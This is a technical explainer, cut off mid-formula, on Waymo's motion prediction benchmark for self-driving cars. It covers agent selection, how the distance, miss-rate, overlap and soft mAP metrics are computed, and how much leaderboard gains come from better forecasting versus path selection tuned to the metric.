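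Every entrant receives the same list, so it gives no one an unfair advantage. But test set scores may overstate how well the models would forecast agents that are not on the list.

### Results on other sets of agents

Researchers often use Waymo's data or metrics with a different choice of agents, and the choice alone can change a result considerably. For example, in *Prediction-Driven Motion Planning* (2025), Steiner, Wagner and colleagues trained a smaller version of the SceneMotion model on nuPlan, a dataset for testing motion planners, which work out the path a self-driving car should take. nuPlan has no list of agents to predict, so they imitated Waymo's list by giving every agent's path an interest score based on its total change of heading, sideways deviation, acceleration and progress, and choosing the highest-scoring agents of each type. They scored the same model once on these agents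 and once on the recording car alone, averaging over forecasts of three, five and eight seconds.

| | Selected agents | Recording car only |
|---|---|---|
| mAP, a precision score from 0 to 1 | 0.369 | 0.482 |
| Average distance error of the closest path | 0.44 m | 0.34 m |
| Final distance error of the closest path | 1.08 m | 0.73 m |
| Miss rate | 15.6% | 7.7% |

The same model's miss rate was half as high for the recording car as for the selected agents. Selection is only part of the reason. For the selected agents, Steiner and colleagues scored joint predictions of up to eight agents, which is harder than predicting the motion of one car. The figures for selected agents are also averages over vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists, while the recording car is always a vehicle.

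*Contextual Reliability* (2023), a study of which features a model should rely on in which situations, makes a similar choice on Waymo's own data by predicting only the path of the recording car. Its results therefore can't be compared with those on the leaderboard, even though it uses MultiPath++, a model that others have entered in the challenge.

Restricting the test to vehicles is also common. Feng, Bahari and colleagues (2024), in *UniTraj*, combined several datasets into one framework for predicting vehicle paths and found that models did much worse when moved from one dataset to another. Leaving out pedestrians and cyclists makes such a comparison easier, but it changes the score. The results of the LSTM that Ettinger and colleagues ran on the standard test set show how:

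| At eight seconds | Vehicles | Pedestrians | Cyclists | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance error of the closest path | 1.34 m | 0.64 m | 1.29 m | 1.09 m |
| Miss rate | 24% | 13% | 28% | 22% |
| mAP | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

Reporting only vehicles would raise this model's distance error 23% above the official average, because that average includes pedestrians, whose slow movement keeps their errors small. It would also slightly improve the model's mAP. The same restriction can therefore make a model look worse on one metric and better on another, so no single correction would make the results comparable.

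Waymo's Sim Agents benchmark uses the same recordings but requires a model to simulate every agent in the scene. *SceneDM* describes the task as producing 32 possible futures for each of up to 128 agents. The benchmark scores these futures by how closely their distribution resembles real traffic. The tf.Example format also has room for 128 agents, but MetaDrive's example window has 211 tracks, so even a result for "all agents" depends on which agents the researchers kept.

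Ettinger and colleagues chose not to compare their results with results from other datasets because they thought differences in the data, such as noise in the tracks, could change the metrics dramatically. The same caution applies to comparing two papers' results on Waymo's data if the papers scored different agents.

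## How is a prediction scored?

For each listed agent, Waymo compares up to six predicted paths with the recorded path. It computes six metrics at 3, 5 and 8 seconds after the current moment, which correspond to the 6th, 10th and 16th predicted positions. minADE and minFDE are distances in metres. The miss rate and the overlap rate are shares of failed predictions. mAP and soft mAP are precision scores between 0 and 1 that also depend on the model's confidence values. Soft mAP decides the ranking.

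### Distance errors: minADE and minFDE

The *minimum average displacement error* (minADE) is the average distance between the true path and the closest predicted path. Let y(t) be the agent's true position at time t and xₖ(t) its position in predicted path k. If n positions fall before or at the evaluation time T (6, 10 or 16 of them), then

minADE = minₖ (1/n) Σₜ ‖xₖ(t) − y(t)‖

where the double bars mean straight-line distance. In words: work out the average error of every path, then keep the smallest. The *minimum final displacement error* (minFDE) does the same with the last position only:

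minFDE = minₖ ‖xₖ(T) − y(T)‖

The path with the smallest average error may not be the one that ends closest, so the two numbers can come from different paths. The closest path can also change with the evaluation time.

For a pair of agents, A and B, Waymo adds the errors of the two before it takes the minimum:

joint minADE = ½ minₖ [ADEₖ(A) + ADEₖ(B)]

ADEₖ(A) is the average error of agent A's path in joint prediction k, and joint minFDE has the same form. Suppose one joint prediction is off by 1 metre for A and 5 metres for B, and another is off by 4 metres for A and 1 metre for B. If the agents were scored separately, each one's best path would have an error of 1 metre. Joint scoring averages the two agents' errors within each prediction, which gives 3 metres for the first and 2.5 metres for the second, so minADE is 2.5 metres.

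Researchers often average minADE over the three evaluation times, which gives early positions extra weight. The first six positions are included in all three averages, while the last six are included only in the 8-second average. For any given path, each of the first six positions counts about five times as much as each of the last six.

### The miss rate and its limits

A distance in metres treats every direction alike, but two metres too far along a lane is a smaller mistake than two metres to the side. The miss rate has separate limits for the two. Waymo takes the error at time T, splits it into a lengthwise and a sideways part, and compares each with its limit. If at least one of the six paths is within both limits, the prediction is a match. If none is, it is a miss, and

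miss rate = misses / agents predicted

The limits grow with the evaluation time, since the distant future is harder to predict. They also depend on the agent's speed v at the current moment, through a scale factor:

- 0.5 if v is below 1.4 m/s
- 0.5 + 0.5 × (v − 1.4) / (11 − 1.4) if v is between 1.4 and 11 m/s
- 1 if v is above 11 m/s

For an agent that starts at 6.2 m/s (22 km/h), the fraction is 4.8 / 9.6, or one half, and the scale is 0.75. The full limits at 8 seconds are 3 metres sideways and 6 metres lengthwise, so this agent's limits are 2.25 and 4.5 metres. The table gives the sideways limit first and the lengthwise limit second.

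| Evaluation time | Below 1.4 m/s | At 6.2 m/s | Above 11 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 0.5 m, 1 m | 0.75 m, 1.5 m | 1 m, 2 m |
| 5 seconds | 0.9 m, 1.8 m | 1.35 m, 2.7 m | 1.8 m, 3.6 m |
| 8 seconds | 1.5 m, 3 m | 2.25 m, 4.5 m | 3 m, 6 m |

The limits depend only on initial speed, so a car waiting at a red light has the tightest ones even if it then sets off and covers 60 metres. A car that starts at 50 km/h has the widest, even if it brakes to a halt. Because the limits apply on either side of the true position and both ahead of and behind it, the widest form a rectangle 6 metres wide and 12 metres long at 8 seconds. Lanes are about 3.5 metres wide, so a predicted position could be mostly in the next lane and still count as a match.

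Other benchmarks use the same name for a different measure. Argoverse 2 counts a match if a path ends within 2 metres of the true endpoint in any direction, according to *Towards Metric-Agnostic Trajectory Forecasting* (Knoche, de Geus and Leibe, 2026). That circle covers 12.6 square metres, while Waymo's rectangle at 8 seconds covers 72 square metres for a fast agent and 18 for a slow one.

A pair of agents is a miss unless at least one joint prediction places both agents within their own limits. If one joint prediction is right only about one agent and another is right only about the other, the pair is still a miss. The joint miss rate is the fraction of pairs that are missed.

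Waymo's formulas for the test require the error to be smaller than the limit but omit the absolute value, so code that follows them literally would pass a path that ends 50 metres off on the negative side. *Evaluating Multi-modal Trajectory Predictions For Autonomous Driving* (Ettinger and Anguelov, 2022), Waymo's patent application for its precision metric, makes clear that the end of the path must lie "within" the limits of the true position.

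### Two definitions of sideways

Splitting an error into lengthwise and sideways parts requires a reference direction, and Waymo has published two. On its challenge pages, Waymo uses the agent's true heading at the evaluation time T. In the 2021 paper, Ettinger and colleagues use the agent's heading at time 0, the current moment. The two headings are the same for an agent that drives straight.

They differ for a car that turns. Suppose a car is heading east at 6.2 m/s, turns left, and is heading north eight seconds later. Its limits are 2.25 metres sideways and 4.5 metres lengthwise.

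| Where the predicted path ends | Using the heading at T (north) | Using the heading at time 0 (east) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 m behind the car | 4 m lengthwise: match | 4 m sideways: miss |
| 4 m to the side of the car | 4 m sideways: miss | 4 m lengthwise: match |

Ettinger and colleagues wanted different criteria for a wrong lane and a wrong speed. The challenge pages' version suits that purpose better, because after a 90-degree turn their formula applies each criterion to the other error.

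The paper and the challenge pages also appear to differ on how speed affects the limits. The pages scale both limits by the agent's initial speed, while in the paper's formula the lengthwise limit depends on a velocity vₓ and the sideways limit on a velocity v_y. The notation suggests that these are the velocities along and across the agent's heading. If so, v_y is close to zero for almost every vehicle, and the sideways limit at 8 seconds would be 1.5 metres for a fast car, instead of the 3 metres given by the pages' rule.

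Waymo's released scoring code probably follows the challenge pages on both points. Knoche and colleagues describe the match window as a rectangle aligned with the true heading at the end of the forecast, whose size depends on the last observed velocity. They chose their model's paths to fit such rectangles, and it got higher precision scores on the evaluation server than the earlier models they list. This result would be surprising if the server aligned the rectangles with the initial heading, but it is indirect evidence. Someone who wants to reproduce a score should run the official code, as Feng and colleagues did for the validation set, rather than rebuild the test from the 2021 formulas.

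### The overlap rate

The overlap rate is a rough check for predicted collisions. Waymo takes the path with the highest confidence, places the agent's box along it, and checks whether the box overlaps another agent's recorded box at any time step. The submission contains only positions, so the box's heading comes from the direction between consecutive positions. Agents not yet visible at the current moment don't count.

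overlap rate = agents with at least one overlap / agents predicted

For a pair of agents, Waymo uses the joint prediction with the highest confidence. It counts an overlap between the two predicted paths or between either path and any other agent, but it counts each pair at most once.

The other agents follow their recorded paths, whatever the model predicts. Suppose a model's top prediction has car A going first at a merge where car B actually went first. A's predicted path may then overlap with B's recorded one, even though B would have waited in the predicted future.

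Ettinger and colleagues computed a single-agent version of the overlap rate on the standard validation set. Their LSTM's top predicted path overlapped another agent for 27.9% of vehicles, 22.9% of pedestrians and 22.1% of cyclists. The constant-velocity forecast did almost as well for cyclists, at 22.3%.

### mAP and soft mAP

A planner has to weigh six predicted paths by how likely each one is. The distance errors and the miss rate don't test whether a model's confidences are any good, because a model can assign its best path a confidence of 1% without worsening its scores. Ettinger and colleagues therefore borrowed *average precision* from object detection, where a program draws boxes on an image and assigns a confidence to each.

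The calculation starts by sorting the agents into eight behaviour buckets by their true paths: stationary, straight, straight-left, straight-right, left, right, left U-turn and right U-turn. The challenge pages don't define the boundaries between them. Ettinger and Anguelov give one possible rule, which is to keep a typical path for each bucket and choose the one whose end is closest to the end of the true path. (Waymo revised its sorting logic in 2024.)

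Within a bucket, the scoring program then does the following:

1. It labels each predicted path. A path outside the limits is a *false positive*. If an agent has one or more paths inside the limits, the one with the highest confidence is a *true positive*.
2. It deals with duplicates, meaning any further paths inside the limits for the same agent. Under mAP they are false positives. Under soft mAP the program ignores them.
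3. It puts the paths of all agents in the bucket into one list, sorted by confidence.
4. It goes down the list and computes precision and recall at each confidence level.

*Precision* is the share of paths counted so far that are true positives. *Recall* is the number of true positives so far divided by the number of true paths in the bucket, including the paths of agents the model missed altogether.

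Suppose a bucket contains two agents with two predicted paths each. Both of agent A's paths match its true path, with confidences of 0.9 and 0.7. Agent B's first path, with confidence 0.8, misses, and its second, with confidence 0.5, matches. The bucket has two true paths, one per agent, so each true positive adds one half to the recall.

| Confidence | Path | Under mAP | Precision | Recall | Under soft mAP | Precision | Recall |
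|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | A, match | true positive | 1/1 | 1/2 | true positive | 1/1 | 1/2 |
| 0.8 | B, miss | false positive | 1/2 | 1/2 | false positive | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 0.7 | A, duplicate | false positive | 1/3 | 1/2 | ignored | | |
| 0.5 | B, match | true positive | 2/4 | 2/2 | true positive | 2/3 | 2/2 |

The average precision (AP) is the area under the curve of precision against recall, after a correction called *interpolation*. At each level of recall, the program replaces the precision with the highest precision found at that level or any higher one. As a formula:

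AP = Σ (increase in recall) × (highest precision at that recall or above)

Under mAP, the interpolated precision is 1 over the first half of the recall range and 0.5 over the second, so the area is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. Soft mAP differs here only in how it treats agent A's duplicate, which raises the precision over the second half to 2/3 and the area to 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2/3 ≈ 0.83.

The list mixes predictions for different agents, so a confident mistake about one reduces the credit for a correct prediction about another. If B's miss had a confidence of 0.95 instead of 0.8, it would rank ahead of A's correct path, at the top of the list. AP would fall to 0.5 under mAP and to 0.67 under soft mAP, although the paths had not changed. The soft mAP figure here depends on interpolation, because the program replaces the precision of 1/2 at the first true positive with the 2/3 reached further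 down the list.

mAP depends only on the order of a model's confidence values, so a model could divide all of them by 100 and keep its score. Ettinger and colleagues describe mAP as a measure of how well a model's confidence is calibrated, which is true only in a loose sense. Strictly, calibration means that stated probabilities match how often things happen, as when it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain.

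Missed agents also limit AP. An agent with no matching path never adds to recall, so a model that misses 30% of the agents in a bucket cannot have an AP above 0.70 there.

In the joint task, Waymo assigns each pair of agents one type and one bucket. The type is that of the rarer agent, so a car and a cyclist count as a cyclist pair. The bucket comes from the true path of the first agent in the pair, a choice that Waymo calls arbitrary. A "cyclist, left U-turn" result could therefore come from a car making a U-turn near a cyclist who rides straight.

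### From 72 results to one score

mAP at one evaluation time, for one type of agent, is the plain average over the buckets:

mAP = (AP₁ + AP₂ + … + AP₈) / 8

Soft mAP has the same form. The ranking score averages soft mAP over the three evaluation times and the three types of agent, so if no bucket is empty, it combines 3 × 3 × 8 = 72 AP values, each with a weight of 1/72. One behaviour of one type of agent then has a total weight of 1/24, or about 4%, across all three times. Waymo uses the miss rate as a secondary metric.

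The distance errors, the miss rate and the overlap rate are not split into buckets, so every agent of a type counts equally and these metrics mostly reflect common behaviours. If an entry gets better at straight driving but worse at U-turns, its miss rate can improve while its soft mAP gets worse.

### What each metric rewards

| Metric | What improves it | What has no effect on it |
|---|---|---|
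| minADE | One path that stays close to the true one | Confidence values; how bad the other paths are |
| minFDE | One path that ends close to the true position | The same, and the route taken to the end |
| Miss rate | One path that ends within the limits | The same as minFDE, and how close the path ends within the limits |
| Overlap rate | A top path that stays clear of other agents | The other paths; whether the top path is accurate |
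| mAP | Correct paths ranked above wrong ones, without duplicates | The route; closeness within the limits; the size of the confidence values |
| Soft mAP | Correct paths ranked above wrong ones | The same as mAP, and duplicates |

A model can't do its best on all of these metrics at once with only six paths. Suppose a fast car is certain to go straight on, but its speed is uncertain, so it is equally likely to end up anywhere along a 12-metre stretch. A single path to the middle of the stretch is never more than 6 metres off, so it always matches, with an average final error of 3 metres. Six paths spread evenly along the stretch would cut minFDE to 0.5 metres. They wouldn't improve the miss rate, which is already zero, and could lower soft mAP, because any path that ended more than 6 metres from the car would be a false positive. To improve soft mAP, a model should use its other five paths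 for different manoeuvres, such as a turn or a stop, and give them low confidence. Knoche and colleagues showed that the conflict can be large. On the test set, one trained model scored a soft mAP of 0.50 or 0.16, depending on which metric its six paths were chosen for.

Ettinger and colleagues compared minADE and mAP as their best LSTM predicted more paths. minADE kept falling at all three evaluation times, but mAP peaked at three paths for the 3-second and 5-second forecasts and at six paths for the 8-second forecast.

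The fall in minADE comes partly from scoring more paths. Adding a path to a set can't make the closest one worse, and even a random guess will sometimes be closer. Ettinger and colleagues call the improvement artificial. In their comparison, part of the LSTM's advantage in minADE over the constant-velocity forecast came from having six paths for each agent instead of one.

Under mAP, an extra path may raise recall by matching an agent that the model would otherwise have missed, but it may also be a false positive. Wrong or duplicate paths lower the score only when they rank above correct paths for other agents. In the paper's precision-recall curves for vehicles at 3 seconds, more paths gave higher recall but a smaller area under the curve. At 8 seconds, mAP peaks at a higher number of paths, probably because an agent could be in more distinct places by then, so extra paths are less likely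 to be duplicates.

The experiment used one fairly weak model and the stricter mAP, so six may not be the best number for a current model under soft mAP. Results from stronger models support the general point that distance errors and precision can disagree. Feng and colleagues trained two forecasting models on Waymo's data: MTR, which won the 2022 motion prediction challenge, and their own version of Wayformer. They scored both on the validation set with Waymo's official tool.

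| Average over the three types of agent | MTR | Wayformer |
|---|---|---|
| minADE | 0.62 m | 0.56 m |
| minFDE | 1.24 m | 1.15 m |
| Miss rate | 14% | 15% |
| mAP | 0.41 | 0.26 |

Wayformer was about 10% better on minADE but far behind on mAP. The miss rates were almost the same, so how often the models found the right end point can't easily explain the mAP gap. Duplicate predictions, poorly ordered confidence values or failures in rare buckets could all contribute. Feng and colleagues attribute the low mAP to details their version lacks because Wayformer's original code is not public.

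### Rare manoeuvres count as much as driving straight

Waymo averages over buckets because most paths are alike. If every agent had the same weight, driving straight would dominate the score, and a model that failed at every U-turn would score only slightly lower. Feng and colleagues argue that rare paths can matter more for safety.

Because the buckets have equal weights, raising the AP for cyclists' left U-turns by 0.02 adds as much to the ranking score as raising it by 0.02 for cyclists going straight. Ettinger and Anguelov's patent application also mentions weighting each bucket according to how many true paths it holds. If 59% of paths were straight and 0.5% were left U-turns, the improvement on straight paths would then count 118 times as much as the one on left U-turns.

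The drawback is that a rare bucket's AP rests on few cases. Neither the challenge pages nor the 2021 paper gives the number of agents in each bucket, but other studies allow a rough estimate:

- *Learning Multiple Probabilistic Decisions from Latent World Model in Autonomous Driving* (2024), a paper on planning, sorts the recording car's own paths in Waymo's data into five categories. It finds 59% straight, 25% stationary and 1% U-turns, with the rest divided almost equally between left and right turns. Its categories are not Waymo's: a path is a U-turn if its sharpest bend has a radius of 5.6 metres or less.
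- Feng and colleagues sorted vehicles into Waymo's eight buckets. Straight paths made up 54% to 68% of the total in Waymo's data, Argoverse 2 and nuScenes, and U-turns were very rare in all three. Waymo's data had about twice the share of left and right turns of the other two.
- Feng and colleagues used about 1.8 million vehicle paths for training, and Knoche and colleagues count about 487,000 training windows, which makes 3.7 vehicles per window. At that rate, the 44,000 validation windows contain about 163,000 vehicles to predict. About 4,600 of these windows include a cyclist to predict.

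The next table applies the recording car's shares to all vehicles and cyclists, with U-turns split equally between left and right and an assumed one cyclist in each of the 4,600 windows. Its estimate of the effect of chance is the standard error of a success rate of about one half, √(0.25/n) for n cases, used as an approximation for AP. The last column multiplies this standard error by 1/24, the bucket's weight over all three evaluation times, assuming that the errors at the three times are fully correlated.

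| Bucket | Estimated cases | Standard error of AP | Effect on the ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles, straight | 96,000 | 0.002 | 0.0001 |
| Cyclists, straight | 2,700 | 0.010 | 0.0004 |
| Vehicles, left U-turn | 800 | 0.018 | 0.0007 |
| Cyclists, left U-turn | 23 | 0.104 | 0.0043 |

On these assumptions, the 23 cyclists turning left contribute over 40 times as much noise to the score as the 96,000 vehicles going straight. Predicting one more of these cyclists correctly and with high confidence at all three times could raise the ranking score by up to 0.0018. In the test results that Knoche and colleagues list, the models TrajFlow and IMPACT have soft mAP scores of 0.4710 and 0.4721, a difference of 0.0011. The test set is about as large as the validation set, so a single cyclist could reverse their order.

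These figures are only order-of-magnitude estimates. There may be several times as many U-turns, because Waymo favours turning agents when choosing which agents to score, and some windows have more than one cyclist to predict. With four times as many, the noise from that bucket would halve to about 0.002, which is still larger than the gap between the two models.

Comparing two models on the same test set removes some of the noise, because a cyclist who is hard to predict is usually hard for both. If the models had equal success rates but disagreed about one cyclist in five, the standard error of the difference between their success rates in a bucket of 23 cyclists would still be √(0.2/23), or 0.093. An error of that size would change the difference in the ranking score by about 0.004.

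Feng and colleagues show how much one rare bucket can matter even for vehicles. They trained MTR and AutoBot, a much smaller model, on Waymo's data to predict vehicles six seconds ahead from two seconds of past motion. Their metric was *brier-minFDE*, which adds a penalty of (1 − p)² to minFDE, where p is the probability the model gave to the closest path. Lower scores are better.

| True path | AutoBot | MTR |
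|---|---|---|
| Stationary | 1.50 | 1.09 |
| Straight | 2.21 | 2.13 |
| Straight-left | 2.69 | 2.90 |
| Straight-right | 2.77 | 2.86 |
| Left turn | 2.69 | 2.64 |
| Right turn | 2.99 | 2.83 |
| Left U-turn | 4.32 | 4.58 |
| Right U-turn | 8.06 | 5.96 |
| All vehicles, equal weight for each vehicle | 2.47 | 2.12 |
| Average of the eight rows, equal weight for each bucket | 3.40 | 3.12 |

The last row follows from the others but is not in their paper. MTR is ahead by either average. Its lead comes mainly from the common cases, especially stationary vehicles, when each vehicle has equal weight, but right U-turns account for 94% of the lead when each bucket has equal weight. Without that bucket, the two models would be almost level, at 2.74 and 2.72.

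## How far have scores risen, and how much of the rise is better forecasting?

On Waymo's current leaderboard for marginal prediction, an LSTM baseline has a soft mAP of 0.19. In July 2026 Knoche and colleagues reported 0.50 for a single model. Part of the rise comes from models that make better use of the map and the surrounding traffic. The rest comes from a later step that turns a model's output into the six paths Waymo scores.

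### Test scores from 2021 to 2026

No single leaderboard covers the whole period. *Kraken* (2023), which describes an early entry of the same name, reprints the top of the leaderboard from October 2021, when mAP decided the ranking. *Scaling Motion Forecasting Models with Ensemble Distillation* (Ettinger, Goel and colleagues, 2024) lists later entries, and *ControlMTR* (2024) gives the scores of MTR, the model behind the winning entry of 2022. *RMP* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024), the third-placed team's report on the 2024 contest, includes a full table of that year's results.

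All figures below are for the hidden test set, averaged over the three evaluation times and the three types of agent. An ensemble combines several separately trained models.

| Entry | Leaderboard | Models | Soft mAP | mAP | minFDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPath++ (2021) | 2021 | not given | not given | 0.401 | 1.19 m |
| MTR (2022) | before March 2024 | one | 0.422 | 0.413 | 1.22 m |
| MTR++ | before March 2024 | ensemble | 0.474 | 0.463 | 1.12 m |
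| LSTM baseline | since March 2024 | one | 0.193 | 0.186 | 2.36 m |
| MTR v3 (2024) | since March 2024 | ensemble, with lidar | 0.497 | 0.486 | 1.11 m |
| IMPACT (2025) | since March 2024 | one | 0.472 | 0.461 | 1.15 m |
| IMPACT (2025) | since March 2024 | ensemble | 0.480 | 0.460 | 1.13 m |
| DONUT-NLL (2026), paths chosen for soft mAP | since March 2024 | one | 0.502 | 0.499 | 1.33 m |
| DONUT-NLL (2026), paths chosen for minFDE | since March 2024 | one | 0.165 | 0.114 | 1.03 m |

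Waymo's 2024 change to the behaviour buckets seems to have added about 0.01 to soft mAP, so a small difference between an older and a newer entry is weak evidence of better forecasting.

The LSTM row makes the rise look larger than it was. Its minADE is 1.01 metres averaged over three, five and eight seconds. The best LSTM in Waymo's 2021 paper had 1.09 metres at eight seconds alone, where errors are largest, so the leaderboard's baseline must be a weaker version. A fairer starting point is the stronger LSTM's mAP of 0.22 at eight seconds. *MPA* (2022), which describes an entry derived from MultiPath++, reported 0.29, also at eight seconds.

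From MultiPath++ to DONUT-NLL, mAP rose by about a quarter, while the lowest minFDE in the table is only 14% below MultiPath++'s. Entries near the top by soft mAP often did not improve on minFDE. ModeSeq took second place in 2024 with an ensemble whose minFDE was 1.18 metres, almost the same as MultiPath++'s three years earlier.

### Gains from better models of the scene

To isolate the value of a better scene model, an experiment has to change what the model receives or how it processes it, and leave the output step alone. Waymo's researchers did this with the LSTM in 2021. Every version produced six paths in the same way, but some also received the map, the traffic lights or information about how agents relate to one another. The results are for vehicles in the standard validation set at eight seconds:

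| Information besides the agent's own past | minADE | Miss rate | mAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.63 m | 67% | 0.07 |
| Relations between agents | 1.67 m | 40% | 0.16 |
| Map | 1.54 m | 32% | 0.19 |
| Map and relations | 1.36 m | 26% | 0.22 |
| Map, relations and traffic lights | 1.34 m | 25% | 0.23 |

The extra information halved the distance error and tripled mAP, so the forecasts did get better. Traffic lights added very little, perhaps because the movement of other cars already indicates the state of the lights.

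Later gains of this kind are smaller. Sun and colleagues kept most of MTR's output stage and rebuilt the part that processes the scene. Their single model, RMP, had a soft mAP of 0.457 and a minFDE of 1.17 metres, compared with 0.440 and 1.20 for MTR on the same leaderboard. They also borrowed a training technique that affects which paths the model produces, so the gain can't all be attributed to the new scene processing. The difference was much larger when they deleted all past samples and left only the current one, with a soft mAP on the validation set of 0.408 for RMP and 0.280 for MTR. But such gaps are rare in the benchmark, which has about 97% of the past samples for the agents to be predicted.

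*Mode-as-Sequence* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested a change to the output stage of the model itself. Most models produce their six paths side by side, but the paper's model, ModeSeq, produces them one after another, using the earlier paths as input to the later ones. This makes repetition less likely. With the same scene reader and training rule, the change raised soft mAP on the validation set from 0.410 to 0.414 and lowered minFDE from 1.17 to 1.15 metres.

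### Why the most probable paths make a poor set of six

Many forecasting models produce 64 candidate paths for each agent, but taking the six most probable works badly. In *Rethinking Training & Inference for Forecasting*, Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026) trace this problem to the usual training method.

That method, *winner-takes-all* training, compares all the candidates with the recorded path and adjusts only the closest one. If it adjusted all of them, they would tend to become nearly identical. Wu and colleagues show that the rule closely resembles K-means, a standard method that divides data points among a fixed number of cluster centres. When there are more centres than real clusters, K-means splits the real clusters. Winner-takes-all training similarly splits common manoeuvres among several candidates, so each candidate gets a small share of the probability.

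Suppose a car has a 60% chance of going straight and a 40% chance of turning right. A model splits the 60% among 30 candidate straight paths, at 2% each, and the 40% among four candidate right turns, at 10% each. The six most probable candidates are then the four right turns and two of the straight paths, so the less likely manoeuvre ranks first.

The usual remedy is *non-maximum suppression*, in which a program keeps the most probable path, discards those that end close to it, and repeats this with the rest. Another is to merge neighbouring paths into an average weighted by probability. Wu and colleagues applied both to the same 64 candidates on Waymo's data, and also trained versions that produced the final number of paths directly. They kept five paths instead of six.

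| How the five paths were obtained | MTR, minFDE | MTR, miss rate | Wayformer, minFDE | Wayformer, miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | 6.34 m | 63% | 10.99 m | 70% |
| Suppression | 5.86 m | 59% | 10.78 m | 68% |
| Merging | 3.55 m | 60% | 4.97 m | 76% |
| Direct training | 3.39 m | 56% | 3.71 m | 62% |

Merging cut MTR's distance error by 44% without changing the candidates. For Wayformer, it more than halved the distance error but raised the miss rate. All these errors are several times larger than those on the leaderboard, so only the comparison between rows is informative. The experiment probably also understates how well suppression works, because it discarded only paths that ended within 1.2 metres of a better one. Sun and colleagues used a distance of 2.5 to 3.5 metres, depending on the length of the path.

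Wu and colleagues then kept the paths fixed and retrained only the probabilities, crediting each candidate path in proportion to how well it fit the recorded one. When they took the five most probable candidates, minFDE fell by 10% for MTR and 6% for Wayformer on Waymo's data, and by 31% for Wayformer on nuScenes.

### Choosing paths to suit the metric

Entrants have adapted this selection step to Waymo's ranking since the first year. *MPA* added suppression because its training loss did not directly optimise soft mAP. *Kraken* gives a clearer measure of the step's effect. It merges predicted paths that are so close together that Waymo would probably count both as matches or neither, keeping one of them, or their average, with the combined probability. On the validation set this raised mAP from 0.329 to 0.365 and left minADE almost unchanged (0.663 metres before, 0.668 after). Kraken also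 scored 0.365 on the October 2021 leaderboard, where it came second. A score of 0.329 would have put it fourth.

The Kraken team also fixed the spread of its predicted distribution to imitate Waymo's match limits. A version that learned its own spread had a better minADE (0.635 metres) but a worse mAP (0.355).

Some teams build the metric into training. *EDA* (2023) starts from a set of reference end points and removes near-duplicates before choosing which one to train on the recorded path. Its single model had a miss rate 13.5% below MTR's and also improved on MTR in every other metric. ModeSeq goes further with a training rule that rewards the earliest matching path in the sequence, even if a later one is closer. Knoche and colleagues point out that the rule defines a match with Waymo's own rectangle. In Zhou and colleagues' comparison, replacing winner-takes-all with this rule raised soft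 mAP from 0.414 to 0.423 but worsened minFDE from 1.15 to 1.19 metres.

Model rankings can therefore change with the metric. Sun and colleagues entered a second version of RMP that produced six paths directly, with no suppression. Among the 15 entries in their table, it ranked second for minADE and thirteenth for soft mAP. FMAT had the lowest minADE but ranked fourteenth for soft mAP, ahead of only the LSTM baseline.

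### What ensembles add

An ensemble gives the selection step more candidate paths to choose from. For their 2024 entry, Sun and colleagues trained four variants of RMP, pooled the 64 paths from each, and used suppression to reduce the 256 candidates to six. According to *RedMotion* (2023), the MTR ensemble pooled the output of seven models in the same way, which makes 448 candidates per agent.

| Model | Models combined | Soft mAP, one model | Soft mAP, ensemble | minFDE, one model | minFDE, ensemble |
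|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTR | 7 | 0.422 | 0.459 | 1.22 m | 1.13 m |
| Wayformer | 20 | 0.433 | 0.455 | 1.13 m | 1.14 m |
| RMP | 4 | 0.457 | 0.473 | 1.17 m | 1.13 m |
| ModeSeq | not given | 0.449 | 0.474 | 1.08 m | 1.18 m |
| IMPACT | not given | 0.472 | 0.480 | 1.15 m | 1.13 m |

RMP's gain of 0.015 is slightly more than the gap between second and seventh place in the 2024 table. A ranking that mixes single models with ensembles is therefore weak evidence of which design is better. MTR v3, the 2024 winner, used both lidar and an ensemble, and its test result doesn't separate their effects.

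The gains are also uneven across object types. RMP's soft mAP rose from 0.395 to 0.433 for cyclists and from 0.476 to 0.492 for pedestrians, but fell from 0.501 to 0.492 for vehicles. Cyclists, the rarest type, account for 84% of the net gain.

ModeSeq's ensemble had a higher soft mAP than its single model but a clearly worse minFDE. Since the ensemble's closest path was further from the truth, the gain in soft mAP must come largely from better spacing or ranking of the paths. MTR's ensemble improved on both metrics, which suggests that pooling several models can also yield better forecasts.

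A further experiment supports that view. In their 2024 study of ensembles, Ettinger and colleagues at Waymo trained a single "student" model to imitate the combined output of 20 Wayformer models as well as learn from the recorded paths. On the test set, the original Wayformer had an mAP of 0.412, the student 0.438 and the ensemble 0.446. The student kept about three quarters of the ensemble's gain with 1.36 times the computation of the original model, while the ensemble needed 20 times. If the ensemble's only benefit had been a larger pool to select from, a single model could hardly have gained so much by imitating it. But even this improvement barely changed the distance error, minFDE, which was 1.126 metres for the original and 1.122 metres for the student.

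### One forecast, two sets of paths

Knoche and colleagues propose separating forecasting from selection. A model first learns a probability distribution over future positions without regard to any metric. A fixed procedure, which they call a TraDiE (Trajectory Distribution Evaluation) policy, then picks the six paths that should score best on a given metric if the distribution is right.

Each policy begins by drawing 3,000 possible positions, s₁ to s₃₀₀₀, from the model's distribution for one evaluation time. For minFDE, the policy looks for six points x₁ to x₆ that minimise

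(1/3000) Σₘ minₖ ‖xₖ − sₘ‖

which is the average distance from a sample to the nearest of the six points. It starts from six of the samples, shifts them in 300 small steps that reduce this average, and repeats the search from ten different starting sets. For a car that will probably go straight, most of the six points end up along the straight path, because most of the samples are there.

For soft mAP, mAP and the miss rate, the policy treats each sample as if it were the true position and places Waymo's match rectangle around it. It then:

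1. picks the sample that lies inside the most rectangles
2. sets its confidence to the share of all rectangles that contain it
3. discards those rectangles and repeats the search until it has six points

If the first point lies in 1,500 of the 3,000 rectangles, its confidence is 0.5. If the best remaining point lies in 540 of the other 1,500, perhaps on a right turn, its confidence is 0.18. The six confidences add up to the model's estimate of the chance that at least one path will match. The procedure is a shortcut, since the true soft mAP depends on how the paths of all agents in the test set rank against one another.

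To test the idea, the researchers used DONUT, a model they had built for Argoverse 2. They trained it in three ways. The first was its original winner-takes-all rule. The other two maximised the probability of the recorded path under the whole distribution, by minimising one of these losses:

- whole path: −log Σₖ πₖ Πₜ pₖₜ(yₜ)
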